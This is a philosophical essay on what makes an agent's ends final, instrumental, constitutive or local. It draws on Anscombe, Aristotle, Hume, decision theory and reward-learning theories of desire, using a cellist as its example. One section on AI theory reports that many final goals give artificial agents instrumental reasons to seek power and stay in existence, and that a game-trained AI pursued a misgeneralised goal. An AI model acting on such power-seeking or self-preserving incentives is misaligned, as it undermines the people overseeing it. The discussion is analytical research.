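# What makes an agent's goals final rather than instrumental or merely local

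## Ends, means and what is done for its own sake

In the philosophy of action, an end, or goal, is something an agent pursues or acts for the sake of. The same person may take a job for the money, hum a tune because it came to mind, and spend forty years studying beetles out of love for the subject. Philosophers call an end instrumental when the agent pursues it because it helps bring about a further end, and final when the agent pursues it for its own sake. The distinction is at least as old as Aristotle, who ranked ends by which ones people pursue for the sake of others. Philosophers agree much less about what else an end needs to be final, and therefore about whether humming the tune is the same kind of end as studying beetles.

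Here, as in *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008), an end is something a person does pursue, whether or not they ought to. A person's final end can therefore be silly or wicked.

### A cellist's ends

A cellist practises for several hours a day to win a place in an orchestra at an audition in the spring. She also loves playing, and loved it before anyone offered to pay her. Sometimes, while she waits for the kettle to boil, she taps a rhythm on the worktop because she feels like it.

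A cellist practices scales each morning to improve her chances at an audition. Practicing scales is an instrumental end, and if a pill improved her chances as much, she might take it instead. Playing the cello is a final end because she does it for its own sake.

Some of her ends fit neither description. In the evening she sets out to play a sarabande from one of Bach's suites because she wants to play the cello. Playing the sarabande is a way of playing the cello, rather than a cause of her playing it later. That makes it a constitutive end, one whose achievement is a way of achieving some further end or a part of it. Schmidtz's own example is a two-mile run by someone who wants aerobic exercise, and his example of a part is putting on a tie as part of putting on a suit. Instrumental and constitutive ends go wrong in different ways. Practising scales might not help the cellist at the audition,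 while miming to a recording wouldn't count as playing the cello at all.

One end can be both final and instrumental. Schmidtz says that his categories overlap, and Theunissen, in *The Value of Humanity*, gives the example of a vocation, which people follow both for its own sake and to earn a living. Similarly, the cellist plays the sarabande both because it will be on the programme in the spring and because she loves playing it. Calling her playing a final end therefore means that she pursues it for its own sake, whether or not she also wants other things from it.

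A rough test is to remove the further end and see what the agent still has a reason to do. If the orchestra cancels the audition, the cellist loses her reason to practise scales but still has a reason to play the sarabande. The test provides only evidence, because she might keep practising scales out of habit, or stop playing altogether because she now needs a second job, and neither would show that her original motives were different from what they seemed.

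### Anscombe's "Why?" questions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a method for ordering an agent's ends. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Her best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asking "Why?" at each step, we learn that he is moving his arm to work a pump, working the pump to replenish a house's water supply, and replenishing the supply with contaminated water to poison the people inside.

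The answers all describe the same arm movement, each more broadly than the last. Each new description gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* uses the word "because" to show this structure. The man moves his arm *because* he is pumping, rather than simply moving his arm *and* pumping. Anscombe meant this as an order among the things he is doing, not as a series of steps he runs through in his head.

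We can ask the same questions about the cellist's morning. She is drawing the bow slowly because she is practising the sarabande, practising the sarabande because she is preparing for the audition, and preparing for the audition in order to win it. The last step goes beyond what she is doing now to something in the future, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* says such series often do. Anscombe's condition on steps of this kind is that a person who does one thing so that another will happen cannot also accept that the second won't happen if they do the first. If the cellist accepts that working on the sarabande will spoil her chances, she may still be practising it, but not in order to win.

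The method also shows which results of an action are not among its ends. Suppose the cellist knows that her scales irritate the man downstairs. She irritates him knowingly, but irritating him is not an answer to "Why are you practising?" Anscombe imagined a version of the pumping case in which the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone. She went on to ask whether a person can settle what they intend just by saying so. This is a fair worry, because people lie about their ends and are sometimes wrong about them.

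The point where an action finishes is easy to confuse with the point where asking "What for?" stops making sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes the view of Candace Vogler, a philosopher who builds on Anscombe, that the end of an action is its termination point. Making a salad, for example, ends once you have chopped the nuts, sliced the persimmons and tossed the salad with the dressing. An end in this sense may not matter to anyone for its own sake. A cellist finishes her practice at the last bar, but playing the cello is not something she will complete. Anscombe was looking for the second kind of stopping point, a description of what the agent finds desirable in the thing.

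The tapping on the worktop also raises a difficulty, because the true answer to "Why?" may be "for no particular reason". Anscombe counted this as a proper answer to her question, just as "none" is a proper answer to how much money someone has in their pocket. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails, because "none" gives an amount, zero, while "no reason" corrects the questioner's assumption that there was a reason. O'Brien's example of someone idly drumming their fingers on a table is very close to the cellist at the kettle. A person can act intentionally, as in these cases, without seeing much value in what they do.

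If O'Brien is right about such cases, lacking a further end is not the same as acting for something's own sake. The idle drummer lacks a further end and may see no appeal in the drumming either. The cellist taps to hear the rhythm, which pleases her, so hearing it is an end she pursues for its own sake.

### Final, local and highest

The tapping is therefore a difficulty for anyone who hopes that "for its own sake" will pick out the ends that matter most in a life. The cellist does both the tapping and the playing for their own sake, but the tapping stops when the kettle boils and changes nothing else she does. It is a local end, one that guides the agent only within a particular moment, task or role.

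Whether an end is local depends on its reach, and whether it is instrumental depends on what the agent wants it for. Winning the audition may organise two years of the cellist's life and still be wholly instrumental, if she wants only the salary. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because most small ends are steps towards larger ones. Theunissen writes of a final end giving direction to "more local ends", and her example, which is both local and instrumental, is sharpening a pencil to sketch an argument, with the eventual aim of doing decent philosophy. Tapping out a rhythm is also local, but it is final, at least in the minimal sense.

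A goal can be local because it is brief or because it is narrow. Suppose the cellist wins her place and eventually leads the cello section. In rehearsal she wants the section's bows to move together, and she wants this for its own sake, since no audience would notice. This end lasts thirty years but is confined to one role. She never thinks of it at home, and it has no bearing on where she lives, whom she sees or what she plays for pleasure. An end can also be wide but brief, as in the burst of enthusiasm Theunissen describes, in which someone is ready to treat writing as a reason in all sorts of future situations but loses that readiness when they sit down to write.

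The goals people adopt in games are usually both brief and narrow. Nguyen argues that players get the distinctive experience of a game only if they take on its temporary ends "as something like final ends". Someone absorbed in a game of chess intensely wants to checkmate the opponent, but stops wanting this when the game is over. If Nguyen is right, a person can experience an end as final even though it is confined to one task.

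An agent can pursue things for their own sake without having a highest end, a single end for the sake of which they pursue all their others. The cellist may play for the sake of playing, and also look after her garden and her friendships for their own sakes, with no single end that all three serve. Aristotle thought there was a highest end, and readers often take "final end" in his work to mean just that. Theunissen's account of final ends doesn't assume that any end is the most final, or require that a final end be one the agent would never give up under questioning. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, distinguishes "noninstrumental" value from "final" value and keeps the second term for the most complete good, such as a life lived well. Most of the writers on value discussed below use "final" for anything valuable for its own sake.

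### Ends and the value of things

Something is an end only if an agent takes it as one, as Theunissen says in the earlier work. A thing can, however, be valuable to someone without being one of their ends. Schmidtz's car is always valuable to him, but it becomes something to pursue only when he parks it on a hill and the brake fails. Similarly, the cellist's instrument is precious to her while it sits in its case, and getting it back would become an end if somebody stole it.

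Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, goes further, arguing that a person or an object cannot literally be a goal at all. One can aim to listen to Lucy or to learn from her, but one cannot aim to bring about Lucy herself. This seems right for ends in the ordinary sense, and it means that what people value will often differ from their ends, even when the two are closely connected.

Whether a thing is valued for its own sake is also a separate question from whether it has value in itself. In the classic statement of this point, *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996, first published in 1983) argued that philosophers had merged the distinction between final and instrumental goods with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains that "final" and "instrumental" describe how we value things, for their own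 sake or as means, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how things have their value, in themselves or from some other source. A thing could then be good as an end and still owe its goodness to something outside it, such as people's interest in it.

Langton thinks the scheme needs revision. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone valued it, so "instrumental" must describe a way of having value as well as a way of valuing. A man may also value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, without valuing it for its own sake or as a tool. The revised scheme still distinguishes how people value a thing from the value it has. A miser values money for its own sake, though money has only instrumental value, and a child can love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though Langton says the bear has no value.

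Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept Korsgaard's conclusion but reject her argument for it. They define intrinsic value as value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and final value as the value it has for its own sake. They say that Korsgaard's talk of the "source" of value confuses the features that make a thing good with whatever makes those features count. In their chess analogy, a move is legal because of the position on the board, even though the rules that make the position count are human conventions external to the board. Similarly, a thing's value might come from human desires, but if people desire it purely for its internal features, its value would still be intrinsic.

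Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen look for something valuable for its own sake because of how it is related to other things. Their example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it just because it was hers, a relation to Diana that an identical dress from the same workshop would lack. One might object that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with her. They reply that a wish for connection may well explain how people came to value the dress without making their attitude instrumental. Admirers who idolise Diana don't simply find the dress useful for something.

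Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that Diana's dress has final value. Tucker argues that the dress would not have the value it has if Diana had been a villain, so its value derives from the value of her life. Value that derives from something else is not final, and Tucker calls the dress's value sentimental. The argument depends on a strict reading of "for its own sake", on which nothing else's value may help explain why the thing is worth caring about. I think a defender of the dress can reasonably reject that reading, because what explains an attitude is different from what the attitude is about.

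The distinction that the dress illustrates matters more for an agent's ends than the example itself. The worth of the cellist's playing may depend on listeners, on a musical tradition and on who taught her, but she can still play for the sake of playing. The miser pursues money for its own sake, however little it is worth in itself. We could not work out an agent's final ends from a list of the things that have intrinsic value, even if the list were correct.

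Whether one of the cellist's ends is final has to depend on something about her. The simplest proposal is that she need only pursue it for its own sake, which would make hearing the tapped rhythm as much a final end of hers as playing the cello. Theunissen asks for more, borrowing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's example of an ice cream, which a person can want for its own sake without valuing it. The question is whether wanting and pursuing are enough, or whether the cellist must also value playing, let it guide her choices over the years, keep playing rather than merely approve of it from a distance, and be liable to grieve if a hand injury stopped her.

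## The view that a final end is where the reasons stop

On the simplest view, an end is final if the agent pursues it, and not only for the sake of something further. The agent need not think the end good, feel anything about it or still have it tomorrow. Suppose we ask the cellist why she practises scales, then why she wants to win the audition, and so on. Her final ends are the points where her reasons stop. Her answers may stop elsewhere, since people can be wrong about their ends or may stop answering early.

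### Aristotle's regress and his grades of finality

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, gave the classic argument that the reasons must stop somewhere. We pursue some ends for the sake of others, as when people make bridles for riding and ride to war for victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series of ends would go on to infinity, "so that our desire would be empty and vain". Aristotle assumes that our desire is not vain and concludes that we must want something for its own sake.

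An endless series would make desire vain because an instrumental end is worth pursuing only if the next one is. If the cellist wants the orchestra job only for the salary, she has no reason to want the job unless she has a reason to want the salary. In an endless series, every end depends on the next in this way, so the condition is never met. The same is true of a circle, which Aristotle doesn't mention in his argument. A man who works only to eat, and eats only to be able to work, has just two ends, but each is still worth pursuing only if the other is.

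The argument shows that something has gone wrong with such a man, rather than that he couldn't exist. It also leaves open how many stopping points there are, although Aristotle goes on to look for a single highest end.

Aristotle also ranked ends by how final they are. We choose wealth and flutes for the sake of something else, so they come lowest. Honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues are more final, because we choose them for themselves as well as for the sake of happiness. Happiness is final without qualification, because we always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else. The simple view counts everything above wealth and flutes as final, so its definition needs the "only" in "not *only* for the sake of something further".

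The two rankings also differ in that Aristotle's concerns what is *worthy* of pursuit for its own sake, while the simple view's concerns what an agent does pursue for its own sake. For Aristotle, wealth is "merely useful", whoever wants it, but on the simple view it is one of the miser's final ends.

Aristotle's discussion of honour illustrates how to test whether an apparent final end really is final. People who seek honour, he says, want it for their virtue, from those who have practical wisdom and those who know them. Someone who wanted honour purely for its own sake would presumably take it from anybody. Aristotle concludes that these people seek honour to assure themselves of their own goodness. That is plausible, but they may instead want the honour of good judges in particular for its own sake, so we need to describe an end correctly before we can say whether it is final.

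### Hume's two chains

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises to keep his health, and he wants his health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume calls avoiding pain an ultimate end.

The man might also have answered the second question by saying that he needs his health for his work, that he cares about his work because he wants money, and that he wants money because it buys pleasure. Hume says it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. Both sets of answers could be true of the same man. His health would then serve two final ends, and if he retired rich he would still have a reason to avoid getting ill.

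Hume argues, much as Aristotle does, that one thing can't always be a reason for wanting another, so people must want something on its own account. He also concludes that reason can tell a man that exercise preserves health but can't account for his ultimate ends, which "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments and affections of mankind". The simple view requires only the first claim, that reasons stop. Someone who thinks we can recognise by reason that pain is bad can still agree that avoiding pain is a final end.

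### What the utility function scores

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives the view a more exact form. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act $a$ is the sum, over all outcomes $o$, of the probability of the outcome given the act times its utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

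The agent's final ends are whatever the utility function scores. Anything else has only instrumental value, which it gets by making high-scoring outcomes more likely.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of deciding whether to give penicillin to your sister, who has pneumonia. Her living has a utility of 1 and her dying has a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the expected utilities are also 0.9 and 0.3, and you give her the penicillin. The penicillin itself doesn't appear in the utility function. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, you would stop wanting to give it to her, even though your utility function hadn't changed.

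Instrumental ends therefore change when the agent's beliefs about causes change, which helps to identify them. The essay describes instrumental value as a shortcut in planning. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket first works out that they need to drive there, then that they need to get into the car, and so on. The shortcut has limits. Someone who wants to get into their car to drive to the shop wouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, because the car would then be open but useless for the trip.

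*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that goals can also be vague, and that they are sometimes unstated and inferred from behaviour. Few people have anything like a utility function in their heads. The numbers below make the view precise, but the cellist need not calculate with them.

### Would she still do it if it led to nothing else?

Aristotle supports his claim that we choose honour and pleasure for themselves by saying that we would still choose them if nothing resulted from them. But simple arithmetic shows that it would be wrong to define a final end as one the agent would still pursue if it led to nothing else.

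Suppose that a morning's practice is worth 6 to the cellist in itself, because she loves playing. It also gives her a 0.3 chance of a prize worth 40, and it costs her 8 in lost sleep and sore wrists. A morning off is worth 0. The expected value of practising is

$$6 + 0.3 \times 40 - 8 = 10,$$

so she practises. Now take away the prize. Practising is worth $6 - 8 = -2$, so she stays in bed. By the proposed definition, playing was never a final end of hers. But it was worth 6 to her the whole time. The definition confuses whether she wants to play for its own sake with whether she wants it *enough* to pay the cost by itself.

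People can act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction. If giving brought only one of these benefits, she would keep the money. It would be strange to conclude from this that she doesn't really want to help people.

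Adding bad consequences causes the same trouble as removing good ones. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* first considers defining terminal values, its name for final ones, as those we hold without regard to further consequences. But you would not save your sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her life would still matter to you for its own sake, but you would have a much stronger reason not to save her. The essay solves this by assigning utilities to complete outcomes, so "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with a very low utility.

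A better test would hold everything else the agent cares about fixed and change only the end in question. Here, that means comparing two mornings with the same sore wrists and the same chance of a prize, one with the playing and one without. The morning with the playing is better by 6, whether or not there is a prize to be won. Scales fail this test, because she wouldn't miss them if a morning without them left her just as likely to win and gave her just as much playing. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, recommends a similar way of isolating one variable. People may value biodiversity because it usually brings stable ecosystems and scientific knowledge. To find out whether they also value it for itself, we can ask them about a rare rodent whose extinction would affect nothing else.

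The better test isn't perfect either, because an end's worth can depend on what accompanies it. Suppose the last bar of the sarabande is worth something to the cellist only if she has played the rest. If we hold the rest fixed, the last bar makes a difference, so it passes the test. But it is a constitutive end, because she plays it as part of playing the sarabande. The test works best when the values can be added together, as in the practice example. When they can't, we also have to ask what larger whole she wants.

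### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues suppose that the outcome is guaranteed, rather than taken away. On their first definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it also brought about that outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

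A refined version deals with cases like Alice's donation. On this version, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that would make the other action just as good. For Alice, that set includes helping people, looking good and the tax deduction, but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

We can apply this to the cellist by comparing practising with a morning off. If the morning off somehow gave her the same chance of the prize, it would be worth 12, which is more than the 10 she gets from practising. So she intends to win the prize. If the morning off instead included the playing, without the sore wrists, it would be worth only 6, so the playing alone isn't enough. Since the prize is enough by itself, the smallest set leaves out the playing, and by this definition she doesn't intend the playing at all.

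This result depends on how much practising costs her:

| Cost of practising | Value of practising | Morning off with the prize chance | Morning off with the playing | What she intends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 6 | Both, since only the two together (18) are enough |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 6 | The prize only |
| 13 | 5 | 12 | 6 | Both, since each is enough alone |

She loves playing just as much in every row, but how far that love explains why she practised changes from row to row. At a cost of 8, the chance of the prize alone would have got her out of bed. It may be sensible for a definition of intention to track this difference, but it means that we can't infer a person's final ends from what they intend on a given morning.

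The definition also includes means, as Ward and colleagues want it to. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to work the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if someone had already done it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Both the beans and the coffee meet this condition. To separate them, we would have to use the better test again and ask which outcome affects the robot's utility directly when the others are held fixed.

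Guaranteeing an outcome is still a good way to distinguish ends that usually go together. Ward and colleagues discuss an AI system trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the system, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

### Terminal goals in writing on AI

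Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted the simple view almost unchanged, usually under the name "terminal goals" or "final goals". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, an artificial agent's only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The agent doesn't have to find sand interesting or think that counting it is worthwhile for this goal to be final. The only further condition Bostrom suggests is that, for an agent to have a set of goals at all, the goals may need to be properly connected to how it makes decisions.

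Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains the same idea by imagining aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. Another agent could do the same reasoning without being paid, because it wants paperclips for their own sake. We and the other agent might act the same way until the aliens stopped paying, but paperclips would be an instrumental end for us and a final end for the other agent.

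Because the view doesn't restrict what a final end can be, theorists can ask what agents would do regardless of their final ends. Bostrom argues that many different final goals would give an agent instrumental reasons to do some of the same things, such as staying in existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this kind of claim precise by generating utility functions at random and examining which options the resulting agents are more likely to choose. This method would be much harder to use if a final end had to be sensible or matter deeply to the agent. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) criticizes this literature for largely failing to examine what sort of thing an instrumental goal is.

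The distinction matters in practice when a machine has to learn what someone wants. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell which is true from her choice alone. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning from people's choices can confuse means with ends, because it treats whatever people choose as good in itself, even though they often choose things for their consequences.

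They prove that even a slight confusion can be disastrous. In their example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant stepping stone, and after each visit to the goal it has a long wait before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the stepping stone −1 and the waiting 0, and the wait averages a hundred steps. If the agent's designers mistakenly score the stepping stone at 1 because it leads to good things, a full circuit scores 21 over about 102 steps, or roughly 0.2 per step, while standing on the stepping stone scores 1 per step. So the agent makes the miser's error and stays on the stepping stone forever, where its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

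### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the division between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares it to dividing genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake. There are no terminal genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, hardly ever change because they evolved early and so many later genes now depend on them that they are hard to replace. Calling these genes terminal would still lead to some correct predictions, since other genes do tend to evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

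Ngo thinks that human values develop in much the same way. We start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. We could then describe a person's goals by saying which have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without supposing that some have a special property of being terminal.

The best reply is that Ngo describes where ends come from and how hard they are to dislodge, while the simple view describes why an agent pursues them now. An accountant may have organised thirty years of her life around her job and still be ready to leave it the day she wins the lottery. The job is deeply entrenched, and many of her other plans depend on it, but it is instrumental. Someone else may try surfing once, for no particular reason, and love it from then on, so an end can be final even when it is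 new. Beliefs also affect the two kinds of end differently. A man who eats spinach only for his health will stop if he learns that it does him no good, while a man who likes the taste doesn't need to believe it is healthy.

The genes are also a poor comparison in one respect. We can ask the cellist what she pursues things for, but evolution doesn't pursue anything, so we shouldn't expect to find genes that it pursues for their own sake.

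Ngo is right, though, that means often become ends. The cellist may have started playing to please her parents and carried on because she loved it. On the simple view, an instrumental end became a final one. That description is harder to apply to the years in between, when she played partly out of habit and neither she nor anyone else could have said whether she would stop if her parents lost interest. There may be no fact about whether playing was a final end of hers then. Most people probably don't have a fixed list of terminal goals from which all their others derive, although describing them with a utility function encourages that picture. But the simple view requires only that an agent sometimes pursues a thing for its own sake and sometimes for what it will lead to.

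### What the view leaves out

One advantage of the simple view is that it doesn't assume any particular theory of what is good. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is worth having for its own sake, and someone devoted to the moral law can agree about what it means for an end to be final while disagreeing about which ends ought to be final. The view also requires very little of an agent, so we can apply it to small children, animals, and a machine that counts sand without first settling whether any of them has emotions or a conception of its life as a whole.

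The main objection to this view is that it counts every whim as a final end. In the cellist's utility function, hearing the rhythm she taps on the worktop might be worth 0.1 and playing the cello 6, and that would be the only difference between them. The size of the numbers is also an unreliable guide to how much an end matters in her life, since for five minutes a craving for a cigarette might outweigh everything else she wants that morning. A defender can reply that "final" was only meant as the opposite of "instrumental", and that how much an end matters in a life is a separate question. This reply is consistent, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which ends are central to their life.

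The word "pursues" also raises a difficulty. The cellist isn't pursuing anything while she is asleep, and she does nothing that counts as pursuing music on a two-week holiday without her instrument, but playing the cello is surely still one of her ends. The utility function avoids this problem because it represents her preferences, which rank outcomes whether or not she is doing anything about them. That suggests playing is a final end because she wants it for its own sake, even when she is doing nothing to get it.

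## The view that a final end is what an agent intrinsically desires

The cellist on holiday without her instrument still wants to play for the sake of playing, but the simple view doesn't explain what this wanting consists in. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *In Praise of Desire* (2014) that intrinsic desires are a natural kind (roughly, a category that scientists find useful for explaining and predicting things, like gold or malaria) and that in human beings they are states of the brain. On their account, if a final end is whatever an agent intrinsically desires, the cellist's answer to "Why?" is only evidence about her final ends, much as a patient's account of her symptoms is evidence about her illness.

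Arpaly and Schroeder are mainly interested in morality. They want to show that people act for reasons, and act well, by acting on intrinsic desires. This requires an account of desire as more than "whatever moves us to act", and we can also use that account to identify which ends are final.

### Intrinsic, instrumental and realizer desires

To desire something intrinsically is to desire it at least partly for its own sake, so an intrinsic desire can also be instrumental. A realizer desire is a desire for a constitutive end, something that would count as an instance of what the agent intrinsically desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a person woken at night by a drunk wants not to yell at him, because keeping quiet would be a way of being civil.

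Intrinsic desires are basic in this scheme because instrumental and realizer desires arise when an intrinsic desire combines with a belief. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder think that instrumental and realizer desires are not interesting apart from the intrinsic desires behind them.

People can intrinsically desire many kinds of things. Schroeder's examples, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), include tasting peaches, not telling lies, and the Montreal Canadiens winning the Stanley Cup. The theory is about standing desires, which a person still has while asleep or under anaesthetic, so the sleeping cellist is not a problem for it.

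### Why motivation and pleasure are not part of desire

Most philosophers have assumed that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. The same problem arises for the more careful view that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever we believe will bring it about. If a nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, that belief may itself dispose him to serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

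Some desires also seem to involve no disposition to act. A person might want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Defenders of the standard view can call this a wish rather than a desire, but it is hard to say whether that describes the case correctly or only protects the theory.

Pleasure seems a better candidate, since people usually enjoy getting what they want. But Schroeder thinks mild depression dulls pleasure more than it weakens desire. A depressed cellist might take little pleasure in a rehearsal and still want to play. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that desire normally causes both motivation and pleasure but could exist without either, just as an infection normally causes a fever but is not itself a fever.

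This also helps in judging how strong a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes someone who wants a girl called Cecilia to do well, and who does more for her when cheerful and wide awake than when tired. The desire is presumably just as strong when the person is tired, even though it has less effect. So a brief craving for a cigarette needn't show that the smoker wants cigarettes more than health.

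### How reward learning works

For Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, not to be motivated to pursue it or to take pleasure in it. They use "reward" in a technical sense, for anything that triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches and sees her smile. If the smile causes a signal in his brain that makes him more likely to step that way again, it was a reward. Juan probably wants the smile as a sign of his partner's approval, which he desires for its own sake.

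The signal depends on how much the reward exceeds what the brain expected. A standard formula for this kind of learning is

$$V \leftarrow V + a(r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the value stored for a cue, which is how much reward the learner expects after it. The reward the learner then gets is $r$, and $a$, which is between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner adjusts. Suppose a light comes on before an animal gets some juice, the juice counts as a reward of 1, and $a$ is 0.5. On the fourth trial the light comes on but there is no juice.

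| Trial | Stored value before | Reward | Difference | Stored value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The light soon has a high stored value, but only the juice contributes to $r$. If the juice never comes back, the light's value will go on halving until almost nothing is left. The same arithmetic applies to something the animal does to get the juice, such as pressing a lever. A means can therefore acquire its own stored value without being a reward, and so without being intrinsically desired.

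This stored value differs from an instrumental desire. A person who learns that a vending machine is empty no longer has any reason to put money in it, but the value in the formula falls only with further experience. That may be why the cellist still feels drawn to her scales in the week after the orchestra cancels the audition.

Means can also become rewards. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. At first, her presence may have only the same kind of value as the light. According to Schroeder, reward learning can eventually make the baby desire her presence intrinsically. For this to happen, her presence must keep producing reward signals even when food and dry clothes no longer follow. Her presence would then have its own $r$ in the formula.

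The theory therefore applies to the years when the cellist played partly for her parents and partly out of habit. Whether playing was a final end for her then depends on whether it would have kept acting as a reward after their approval stopped. There might be an answer even if nobody could have known it at the time, though the change could also have been gradual, with no single day on which playing became a final end.

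### The evidence from the brain

Schroeder identifies the mammalian reward system with a circuit in which cells in the midbrain release dopamine. Pober describes an experiment, published by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in 1992, in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In the early trials the monkeys pressed both levers, and the dopamine system responded when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the system responded when the light blinked and not when the juice arrived.

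The formula explains why the juice stopped having an effect, since a fully expected reward makes $r - V$ zero. To explain the response to the light, we need a fuller version that also includes changes in expectation from one moment to the next. The monkeys couldn't predict when the light would blink, so the blink raised the reward they expected.

To argue that this system also drives action, Schroeder traces the causes of bodily movement back through the brain. When you see a new book on your desk, your brain prepares several possible movements, such as reaching for it or saying "book". The basal ganglia, a group of brain structures, hold all of these back by default. Dopamine signals, together with what you see and think, lead the basal ganglia to release one of the movements, and you reach for the book.

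Two diseases support this picture. In Parkinson's disease, the dopamine cells die. Patients find it harder and harder to start an action or switch to a new one, and a total loss of dopamine in this region causes paralysis. In Tourette syndrome, prepared movements escape the basal ganglia's control, and patients experience the resulting tics as involuntary and alien. Schroeder infers that ordinary action depends on the reward system.

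Another study separated reward learning from conscious memory. People guessed whether an arbitrary picture predicted "rain" or "shine", and after each guess they found out whether they were right. Amnesiacs improved almost as fast as healthy people, though they couldn't recall the sessions. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the sessions but did little better than chance throughout. This is good evidence that reward learning doesn't consist in forming beliefs about what led to what.

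The evidence on pleasure is less direct. Stimulating the reward system causes pleasure, which led the philosopher Carolyn Morillo to conclude that pleasure is activity in that system. Schroeder replies that this activity could be just one of pleasure's causes. In his favour, some drugs produce pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes.

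None of this quite proves that desires *are* states of the reward system. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that every desire might need dopamine to produce action even if some desires came from elsewhere in the brain. Schroeder also argues that patients paralysed by Parkinson's disease still judge that they have reasons to act, so such judgements can't be events in the reward system. But presumably these patients still want their children to be well, so the same argument would seem to rule out desires too. He could answer that the disease destroys the cells that send out the signal and spares the parts of the brain that class things as rewards. Desires would then have to belong to those parts, even when they could no longer drive any learning.

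The neuroscience has also become more complicated. Leonard Katz, reviewing Schroeder's earlier book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2005, noted that dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14 percent of those in the midbrain respond to unpleasant things such as pain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks dopamine makes things attractive to pursue, rather than calculating errors in prediction. Pober cites Berridge's work and a 2022 study by Jeong and colleagues as reasons to doubt that the circuit Schroeder picked out computes reward at all. Pober still considers the more general claim safe, that brains predict rewards and learn from their errors, but leaves open which parts of the brain do this.

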